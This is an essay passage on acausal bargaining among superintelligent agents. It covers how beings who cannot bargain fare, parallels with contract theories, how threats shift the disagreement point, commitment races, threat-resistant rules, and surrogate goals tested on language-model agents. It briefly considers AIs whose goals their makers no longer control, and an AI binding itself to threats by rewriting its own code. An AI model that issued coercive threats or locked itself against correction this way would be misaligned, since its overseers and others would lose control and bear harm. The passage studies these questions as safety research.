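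The models' defaults probably reflect how each company trained them, so the results shouldn't be read as a sample of what superintelligences would value. The defaults also changed between versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the human-welfare answer more often than its predecessor, and Claude Opus 4.6 chose it 20 points less often than Opus 4.5. The differences between companies are a small reason to doubt that artificial minds share a set of values by default. They aren't much evidence about Bostrom's suggestion, though, because he was concerned with AIs whose goals their makers no longer controlled.

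One of the dilemmas, the Empathy Engine, set cosmic cooperation against preventing the intense suffering of trillions of simulated beings. Several models that chose the cosmic answer without a constitution switched to preventing the suffering when given the 90% constitution, and cited its rule about severe harm. The version of Qwen3-235b that reasons at length before answering also switched, but wrote instead that if similar agents across possible worlds all treated suffering as acceptable collateral damage, they would destroy the basis for cooperating with one another. This argument works only if the other cooperators object to the suffering, and Oesterheld's sadists would not.

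## Those who are affected but cannot bargain

The simulated beings in the Empathy Engine have no say in the cooperation that decides what happens to them. They are *moral patients*, beings whose interests matter morally whether or not they can act or bargain. Most of the moral patients we know of could not be parties to an acausal agreement. A hen or a newborn baby cannot work out what distant civilisations want. Minds inside a simulation might be clever enough to work it out, but control nothing that anyone outside wants. A party to an agreement also need not be a moral patient. A paperclip maximiser with no feelings could bargain if it had resources and could predict other agents.

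Bargaining might even create moral patients. If one civilisation simulated another in enough detail to predict its terms, the simulation could contain people who suffer.

A lack of resources does not always exclude a being from the bargain. Oesterheld wants a compromise that gives every superrational agent the same gains, even those who can do nothing for us, so a poor civilisation that reasoned like its partners would get a full share. But a hen cannot cooperate superrationally, so its welfare counts only as far as some party cares about it.

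In Oesterheld's example, an art lover relieves the suffering that blood sports cause in her world because agents elsewhere dislike that suffering. The animals benefit only because of what those agents want, just as a damaged painting would be restored if they wanted it restored. If the agents had loved blood sports, the same reasoning would have led her to hold more of them.

### What a patron's concern is worth

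We can call a party that cares about such beings their *patron*. Suppose some parties enjoy watching simulations full of frightened people. These parties hold 5% of the bargaining weight and each gains 1 unit of utility from the practice. Patrons with 3% of the weight each lose 1 unit, and everyone else is indifferent. The effect on the parties' joint goal is

0.05 × 1 − 0.03 × 1 = +0.02,

so the practice goes ahead. If the patrons held 6% of the weight, the sum would be −0.01 and the parties would ban it. The frightened people appear nowhere in the calculation.

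The weights are also the parties' rates of exchange, so whether the patrons would gain by buying the spectators off depends on how much weight the patrons have. To make up for the spectators' lost unit, patrons with 3% of the weight would have to give up 0.05/0.03, or about 1.67 units, which is more than they lose from the practice. With 6%, they would have to give up only about 0.83 units, so the trade would be worth making.

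The number of victims matters only if the patrons care about it. The table shows the weighted sum when patrons have 3% of the weight, assuming the spectators gain 1 unit regardless of the number of victims.

| How much each patron loses | 1 million victims | 2 million victims | 100 million victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit, however many victims | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| 1 unit per million victims | +0.02 | −0.01 | −2.95 |
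| 1 unit per million, up to 1.5 units | +0.02 | +0.005 | +0.005 |

The patrons in the last row do care about the number of victims, but their concern stops growing before it outweighs the spectators' pleasure, so no number of victims would be enough to stop the practice. If the spectators' pleasure also grew in proportion to the number of victims, patrons like those in the second row could not stop the practice either, because their concern and that pleasure would grow together.

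Patrons can secure some protection for those who cannot bargain. An agent that cares only about reducing suffering will refuse any deal it expects to cause more suffering than no deal. If it joins and the simulations continue, it must expect the other terms to relieve at least as much suffering elsewhere. That may satisfy a utilitarian, though the people in the simulations do not benefit. Patrons who also care about other things offer less protection. Someone who cares about both hens and opera might accept a deal that was worse for hens if it produced enough opera.

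### When two parties find a shared aim

Even this protection covers only the deals that a patron joins. In one of Treutlein's examples, two players gain by cooperating with each other, and a third loses heavily although nobody wants to harm it.

Suppose player 1 likes forests, player 2 likes marshes, and player 3 wants places for birds to live. Without a deal, player 1 plants forests and player 2 makes marshes. Each gets 5 units of utility from its own work and gives 5 to player 3, because birds can live in both. Player 3 provides 5 for itself, so it has 15 in all.

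Players 1 and 2 then discover that they both like observatories. A player that builds observatories gives 4 units to itself and 4 to the other, but nothing to player 3. If both build them, they get 8 each and player 3 gets only the 5 it provides for itself. Each could instead build small observatories in bird reserves, giving 3 units to itself, 3 to the other and 6 to player 3.

| What players 1 and 2 both do | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
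|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue their separate aims | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Build observatories | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Build observatories in reserves | 6 | 6 | 17 |

The reserves are better for all three players than no deal, and they are also the Nash solution if bargaining starts from the first row. But players 1 and 2 can get 8 each by ignoring player 3, who can offer them nothing in return for accepting 6. They would abandon any agreement that gave both of them less than 8, and player 3 would reject any that gave it less than 15. No plan meets both conditions.

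If the utilities measured welfare, Harsanyi's impartial chooser would pick the reserves. With an equal chance of being any of the three players, she could expect about 9.7 units from the reserves, 8.3 from no deal and 7 from the observatories. Someone who cared most about the worst-off player would also pick the reserves, because everyone would get at least 6. Moral theories that disagree about a lot would therefore both favor the reserves, but the two players who could choose them have no selfish reason to do so.

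Nothing important changes if we remove player 3 and count the birds themselves. They had been getting 10 units from the forests and marshes, and now they get none. On Earth, cranes winter in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea, largely because people cannot settle there. A peace agreement that opened the land to building could be very good for both countries and bad for the cranes. Beings who depend on the side effects of other people's projects are at risk whenever those people can gain by agreeing to do something else.

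### Norms that protect the weak

In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, Bostrom himself raises the problem that morality might offer the weak very little if the powerful have more say over the norms that determine what is right. He replies that norms protecting the weak can arise anyway. A community might come to accept that one should help those in need, that everyone's welfare counts equally, or that everyone should have an equal say in what the norms are.

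He suggests several ways this could happen. An elite faction might make a deal with the wider population to defeat a rival faction. Altruists might support such norms. People might also extend their concern by generalising from their own case, or because a nurturing instinct that evolved for their young responds weakly to other creatures too. He also notes that a group can adopt a norm like "Help anyone in need!" because it suits the group at the time, and only learn how much it has committed to when it meets large numbers of needy strangers.

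These mechanisms plausibly explain how humans came to care about outsiders, but most of them would help outsiders less in an acausal bargain. A faction needs the population's support to win, but nobody needs a hen's support. The altruists' influence depends on their bargaining weight, as in the example of the spectators. AIs with unintended goals may have no nurturing instinct to extend to outsiders. Very capable bargainers are unlikely to adopt a generous norm by mistake, since they would probably see what it committed them to.

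Bostrom also points out that benefactors can help the weak either by using their influence to get protective norms adopted or by spending their own resources when no norm requires it. An efficient acausal agreement may rule out the second. Its parties use all their resources to maximise one joint goal, so a benefactor that spent extra on hens would break the terms. The joint goal already includes the benefactor's concern for hens, but only according to the benefactor's weight in that goal.

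A generous member of the cosmic host might instead give away some of its influence, or a norm might grant every entity an allowance of influence over the other norms. Bostrom makes these suggestions with humans in mind, who could say what they wanted. A hen could not, so it would need a trustee, and someone would have to choose a trustee who cared about hens.

Finally, he says that higher morality may require some care for those who are "contingently" down, though he puts a question mark after the word. If the word means those who could have been strong, the argument is close to Alexander's, in which superintelligences help the weak because they might have been weak themselves. This would cover a civilisation that an asteroid had set back a million years. It less clearly covers hens, because no superintelligence could have been a hen. A duty to care for all weak beings, whatever the parties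 had agreed, would protect hens too, but it would limit the bargain rather than result from it.

A bargain would not guarantee any of these answers, and Bostrom offers them only as possibilities. He also thinks a future with no concern for the weak would be much bleaker than one with some, and he hopes a modest amount would be enough for all lesser beings. This hope is reasonable if the danger is neglect, because a very rich civilisation could feed every hen it had for a tiny fraction of its wealth. It is less reasonable if some parties want the weak to suffer, as the spectators do, because then the victims' welfare conflicts directly with what those parties want, however rich everyone is.

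The weak might get help even without a patron, because any party might itself be weak compared with somebody else. A reader of Critch's *acausal normalcy* suspected that agents lose interest in acausal cooperation as they become more powerful, but thought that uncertainty would soften this. An agent that cannot rule out somebody stronger may take its own mercy as evidence that stronger agents will be merciful to it. Bostrom gives this kind of reason for rescuing the bumblebee, and adds that it doesn't require multiplying the value of one bee by the number of bees and devoting your life to them.

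This is probably the best hope for beings that no party cares about, but a less generous policy might bring the same benefit. An agent could spare only weaker beings that reason as it does. If stronger agents followed that policy too, they would spare the agent, and none of them would have to do anything for bees. Sparing bees as well would be the better choice only if the stronger agents might think the agent's reasoning is at least as different from theirs as a bee's is from ours.

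### The same objection to contract theories

Philosophers have made a similar complaint about contract theories for decades. The lecture notes *Contractualism on animals* give the basic argument. If morality is what rational agents would agree on to govern their dealings with one another, it seems that only rational agents will get basic rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractarianism explains that, on Gauthier's theory, treating truly powerless people as equals is irrational because it brings no mutual advantage. His proviso rules out gains from past domination, but differences in natural talent would remain and could bring domination back.

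Gauthier's contract excludes a being when the others gain nothing by including it. Eggers points out in *Applied ethics A challenge to contractarianism* that an inability to consent expressly should not exclude small children or people in comas, because modern contract theorists have a purely hypothetical agreement in mind.

The objection may also apply to Rawls. According to Stark, in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, Rawls treats the parties as persons with claims to justice, but also accepts David Hume's idea that justice applies only among people of roughly equal ability. That condition seems to leave out people who depend on others for care.

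Some critics think that real societies have worked like contracts among the powerful. In *The Sexual Contract*, Carole Pateman describes an implicit agreement among men to dominate women, and in *The Racial Contract* (1997), Charles Mills describes one among white people to enforce white supremacy. A follower of Gauthier can reply that these contracts were irrational, since women and non-white people could have contributed as equals and everyone would have gained. But on this reply, whether exclusion is wrong depends on what the excluded could have contributed, so the parties have no reason to include anyone who really has nothing to offer.

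In one of several replies from contract theorists, the philosopher Lawrence Becker argues that most disabled people already contribute, or could with suitable accommodation, and that the parties would want insurance for the rest. The insurance argument works if people do not know who will need care. Suppose care costs 100 units a year, one person in ten already needs it, and each of the others has a 1% chance of needing it. If everyone paid the same premium, it would have to be 10.9 units, but a healthy person who knows her own risk has an expected cost of only 1 unit. She might pay somewhat more than that for security, but probably not eleven times as much. Acausal bargainers might insure one another against disaster, but this gives them no reason to protect hens, since none of them is at risk of being one.

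The encyclopedia also describes the reply that contracts depend on trust, and that vulnerable people contribute by trusting those who look after them. This may well be true within a community, but it would do little for vulnerable people in a bargain with distant agents, who rely on predictions and gain nothing from trust between patients and carers elsewhere.

Contractors can insist on protection for those they care about, which is the reply that best fits acausal bargaining. Cohen (2016) argues in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism* that contract theories can justify equal standing for human persons, at least in some respects, and enough standing for many animals to require decent treatment. The encyclopedia gives an example based on his earlier work. Bob will make a contract with Jane only if she grants moral standing to his dog, Rosko. If she agrees and then hurts Rosko,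 she wrongs Rosko himself as well as Bob, even though Rosko took no part in the agreement and could offer nothing.

This answers the complaint that a contract could only ever protect Rosko as Bob's property. But Rosko has his claim because Bob asked for it, so a stray dog has no claim if nobody asks for one on its behalf. Beaudry's *Disability and Contractual Expectations* makes the same criticism of attempts to include people with severe intellectual disabilities. He thinks these attempts either fail to give such people a robust moral status or make that status "merely derivative or contingent".

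A cosmic bargain might have so many parties that almost every kind of victim would matter to at least one of them. That would help, but those parties would still need enough bargaining power to prevail, and they might face others who wanted the opposite. Bob could just as easily have refused to deal with Jane unless she mistreated cats. If she needed his cooperation badly enough and didn't care about cats, she would agree, by the same reasoning that protected Rosko.

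## Threats and the point from which bargaining starts

Suppose Jane can turn Bob down and be no worse off than if they had never met. Bob might get better terms by committing to hurt her if she refuses, and she might then accept a deal that leaves her worse off than if they had never met. An agreement that both accept makes them better off only compared with the disagreement point, which is what happens if they fail to agree. Anyone who can move that point can change the terms, often without having to carry out a threat.

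### How a threat changes the terms

In John Nash's 1953 model, each of two players first commits to something it will do if they fail to agree. These acts determine the disagreement point, and the players then settle on the Nash solution measured from there. Each player therefore picks the act that will get it the best deal, even if it would hate to carry that act out. The *threat point* is the disagreement point that results when neither player could improve its deal by switching acts. Nash proved that his game has exactly one threat point.

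Treutlein gives an example in which each player can help the other or serve only itself, and player 2 can also do harm. The table shows player 1's utility first.

| | Player 2 helps | Player 2 serves itself | Player 2 does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 helps | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Player 1 serves itself | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

Without a deal, both serve themselves and get 3 each. The Nash solution measured from there is for both to help, which gives them 4 each. But suppose player 2 commits to doing harm if there is no deal. Player 1 would still serve itself, so the disagreement point becomes (−3, 2). The Nash solution now maximises

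(player 1's utility + 3) × (player 2's utility − 2),

which gives player 1 only 2.5 and player 2 4.75. (Treutlein prints the result as 5.5 and 2.75, which are the gains over the threat point.) The players get these utilities if player 1 always helps and player 2 helps a quarter of the time and otherwise serves itself. Player 1 would have been better off if nobody had bargained.

The threat works because carrying it out would hurt player 1 much more than player 2. It would lower player 1's utility by 6 units and player 2's by 1. Around the new deal, the players can exchange 2 units of player 1's utility for 1 unit of player 2's, so player 1's loss is equivalent to 3 units of player 2's utility.

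Treutlein also proves that an agreement reached from the threat point is a dependency equilibrium, so the parties' beliefs can support it. If player 1 believes that it will be harmed if it refuses, it expects to do better by accepting 2.5, and because it accepts, it never finds out whether the belief was true.

Agents in separate places can threaten each other too, as long as they care about what happens elsewhere. In the original example, Alice had 10 units and Bob had 5, and the Nash solution gave her about 11.3 and him about 3.8. Suppose Bob could also use his units to make something Alice hates, and each unit spent this way would lower her utility by 3. If he committed to spending all 5 units on it unless they reached a deal, the disagreement point would move from (10, 3.16) to (−5, 0). The Nash solution would then give Bob about 5.2 and Alice about 8.3, which is less than the 10 she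 could get if both went their own way.

Someone who hates suffering wherever it occurs may be especially easy to threaten, because almost anyone with resources can cause suffering. A paperclip maximiser is much harder to threaten, because the worst a distant agent can do is make no paperclips. If threats work, compassionate parties may therefore get worse terms.

### Whether capable agents would make threats

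Nash's players choose their threats simultaneously, but an agent might do better by committing first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel leaves the other with no good option but to swerve. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about the consequences of their choices have a reason to make such commitments quickly. They will threaten anyone likely to give in, and will give in to credible threats themselves, because they don't care how the choice in front of them came about.

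In acausal bargaining, which agent commits first depends on how much each has worked out about the other when it commits, not on which acts earlier in time. An agent that has already predicted another's commitment has to adapt to it, so it may want to commit before thinking that far. Kokotajlo adds that an agent can't bluff if others can read its reasoning. Each agent gains by stopping early, even though all of them would benefit from thinking for longer.

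Agents could end up in conflict even if they only wanted to protect themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing bullies. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash solution, while the other defines it as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In the earlier example of dividing 100 units, the Nash solution gave the first party 66.7 units, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gave the second 38.2. If each insists on its share, their demands total 104.9 units, and both have committed to fight over the difference.

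The main reply is that capable agents would refuse to give in, which would remove the reason to threaten them. In Treutlein's example, Player 2 gets 4.75 if its threat works, 2 if it carries the threat out, and 4 from a deal without threats. If it can't tell who will refuse, threatening does better than the deal only if more than about 73% of the players it might face would give in. So refusal can deter threats even if many agents would give in. A functional decision theorist has a reason to refuse, because she asks which policy would be best given that others predict it. Someone who considers only the choice in front of her would give in, because she would get 2.5 rather than −3.

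But refusing prevents a threat only if the other party takes the refusal into account before committing. If player 2 wrongly expects player 1 to give in, or commits without checking, both players end up at the threat point. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that a superintelligence could resist acausal influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other party. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, but still thought the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between the parties' demands from turning into a disaster.

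Yudkowsky has suggested a way to limit the damage when agents disagree about fairness. An agent can accept an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the other side gains nothing by making it. Suppose the first party demands 66.7 units, but the second thinks 61.8 is fair. The second can accept with a probability slightly below 92.7%. The first then expects a little less than 61.8 units, so it gains nothing by asking for more, and the two fail to agree only about 7% of the time. The losses from failing to agree grow quickly if their ideas of fairness are further apart.

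Treutlein thinks that rational agents should probably refuse to give in to coercion, and that threats should matter even less in evidential cooperation, where nobody makes an explicit threat. This seems reasonable for agents that have thought carefully about threats, but others may have committed before they had done so. Kokotajlo points out that an AI could bind itself much more firmly than a person can by changing its code, though he isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem. Nobody has observed an acausal negotiation, so the dispute depends on how agents very different from us would reason.

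### Telling a threat from an offer

An agent that wants to refuse threats has to recognise them. Suppose a baker says he will throw away a loaf unless a customer pays $3 for it. This looks like a threat if he would otherwise have given her the loaf, but it is an ordinary offer if he would otherwise never have baked it. Treutlein notes that the distinction between extortion and fair trade depends on some assumed default outcome.

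A natural default is what each party would do for its own sake if it had no hope of influencing the other. By this standard, Bob's refusal to help Alice for nothing is not a threat, because without that hope he would spend everything on himself. His plan to make things she hates is a threat, because he would gain only better terms from it. But a sadist who enjoys making those things would make them anyway, so if Alice had to give him resources to stop, that would be fair trade by the same standard.

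In Chicken, it's hard to find a default that both drivers would accept. A driver who plans to go straight can describe the other's refusal to swerve as a threat to crash into her. The other driver can say the same about her. Two agents that never give in to threats may therefore crash, each convinced that the other was making the threat.

Starting from what each party would do for its own sake can also make a stable agreement impossible, as in the example of the birds. For such cases, Treutlein suggests a starting point which assumes that the others make whichever efficient deals among themselves are worst for the party in question, but do not harm it merely to gain leverage. This lowers player 3's starting point from 15 to 5, because the others might build observatories where the birds used to live. The Nash solution then gives the three players 7, 7 and 11. But players 1 and 2 would still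 have a reason to break away, because they could get 8 each by leaving player 3 out.

### Rules that ignore the power to do harm

The parties could use a bargaining rule that doesn't reward threats, instead of relying on each agent to refuse them. Treutlein recommends looking at the work on *threat-resistant bargaining* that the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor published in 2022. The idea is easiest to see when one person chooses what to do and the other can only pay. Suppose Ned owns the plot next to Olga's house and has three options, with values in thousands of dollars.

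| What Ned does | Worth to Ned | Worth to Olga |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a workshop | 40 | 10 |
| Plants a garden | 30 | 50 |
| Builds a high wall | 38 | −62 |

The garden has the highest total value, 80, so Olga should pay Ned to plant it. How much she should pay depends on where bargaining starts. Suppose they share the gain from agreement equally. If he can commit to building the wall unless they agree, he gets 90 and she gets −10. If they start from the workshop, which he would build for his own sake, he gets 55 and she gets 25.

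Starting from the workshop is a fragile solution, because a small change in Ned's tastes would undo it. If the wall were worth 41 to him, he would build it for his own sake, and sharing the gain equally from there would give him 91.5, so he would have a strong incentive to come to value the wall that much. Under Diffractor's rule, Olga pays just enough to make the garden as good for Ned as his favourite option, plus perhaps a cent. Each of them gets about 40, and if he came to value the wall at 41, he would gain only 1.

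When both parties can act, the rule averages the results of two imagined games. In each game, a different party moves first and the other responds in its own interest. Giving one party the option to destroy another's utility without losing any of its own does not change the terms of the bargain. But a party can still gain by threatening harm that depends on what the other does. Some bargaining problems also have more than one solution under the rule, so the parties would have to bargain over which to use.

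The rule also assumes that everyone adopts it, and the terms it selects may seem unfair. Ned gets almost none of the gain from the garden, though he has to plant it. A baker who has already made a loaf and has no other use for it could charge only about a cent. He could cover his costs by agreeing on a price before he bakes, but distant agents may have no opportunity to agree on terms beforehand.

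### Making threats less harmful

Some researchers have looked for ways to reduce the harm from threats without deciding who should win. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed one in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it *surrogate goals* the following year. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives an agent acting on their behalf, so that others threaten that goal instead of something the person cares about.

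*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless a business owner leaves the local market. The owner could make his AI agent care as much about the rival burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertising. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting what she wants. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100 but the owner's business is unharmed.

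This works only if the rival believes that the agent cares equally about both threats. She also needs a reason to choose the harmless one, since she would otherwise have no preference between them. The owner could give her one by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of advertising. Unlike a policy of never giving in, a surrogate goal doesn't make the rival worse off, so she has less reason to resist it.

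Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 scenarios to test several methods of getting language models to respond to a threat to burn money as they would to an ordinary threat. Instructing the model to do this worked much less well than training it on examples. It also worked less well than a procedure that detected the threat to burn money, translated it into an ordinary threat and showed the model only the translation. One reason for hiding the original is that a model might refuse more readily if it knew that nobody would get hurt. These experiments are some evidence that an AI could have a surrogate goal, but they didn't test whether a rival would trust it.

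Surrogate goals are a special case of *safe Pareto improvements*, which Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. These are changes to how the parties bargain that leave everyone at least as well off as they would have been without the change, however they would have bargained. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates them with a version of Chicken. The players write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, reveal their choices, and then follow a binding agreement about what to do in each case.

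| What the players choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The extra value comes from an act that player 2 would never choose alone. It gives 8 to player 1 and nothing to player 2. If player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", they use this act and player 1 gives 3 to player 2. If both write "dare", they actually crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average of −2 each.

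Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so each player's preferences between the choices stay the same. In both games, daring is better only if the other player's chance of daring is below one in six. The players can therefore accept the agreement even if each expects to win. This assumes that they will play the new game as they would have played the old one, and that they can make binding joint commitments and pay each other. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that such improvements were available much more often when players could pay each other.

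*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses renegotiation instead. Two programs bargain as usual, but if their demands conflict, they move to an outcome that is better for both. Suppose each demands 60% of a resource. Either would get 40% by giving in, so they could each take 40% instead of fighting. They could also agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of waging a real one.

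Making conflict safer may lead the parties to demand more. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, suggests that an agent could reassure others by making the same demands whether or not they took part in the arrangement. But an agent that demands 60% in either case might have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the other party would not take part. DiGiovanni also warns that agents might insist on different safe improvements, which would give them something new to bargain over.

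These remedies are harder to use when agents are too far apart to communicate. The 2024 results assume that each agent can verify how the other would have responded to different commitments. Distant agents would have to predict this, as well as which improvement the other had chosen. Finding a safe improvement may also be difficult. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) give efficient methods for determining whether one exists in some cases and prove that the problem is computationally hard in others.

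### What a coerced agreement can still claim

An agreement made under threat can still have a better outcome than no agreement. If the numbers in Treutlein's example measured welfare, the total would be 7.25 under the coerced deal, 6 if nobody had bargained, and 8 under a deal made without threats. Someone who cares only about total welfare might therefore prefer the coerced deal to no deal. But she couldn't defend it by citing player 1's acceptance, because player 1 accepted only to avoid a harm that player 2 had arranged.

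Coercion also undermines the claim that player 1 ought to keep the agreement. Most people think a promise made at gunpoint does not bind the victim, though it may be wise to keep it. But the person making the threat can still have a duty to keep his side. A kidnapper who has taken a ransom ought to release the hostage, and agreeing to do so gives him one more reason. Similarly, if player 1 does its part, player 2 ought at least to keep its promise to help a quarter of the time, although it should never have made the threat.

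Third parties can have a claim too. A government that signed a ceasefire under threat may have a duty to keep it if breaking it would get civilians killed. But this duty comes from the danger to the civilians, and it would be just as strong if the other side had stopped shooting without any agreement.

A coerced agreement is also poor evidence of what is right. Player 2 gets more than player 1 because it can do a lot of harm while losing little itself. Rawls thought this kind of threat advantage had no place in fairness. Enough refusals or a threat-resistant rule could keep this advantage out of the terms, but the terms might still be unfair for other reasons.

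Safe Pareto improvements leave most of the advantage in place. In the paper version of Chicken, a player who swerves while the other dares gets 3 instead of 1, but the other still gets 5. Both players have good reason to prefer this version to the original game, and anyone a crash might hurt has reason to welcome it. The player who swerved could still fairly complain that she got less because the other was more willing to risk a crash.
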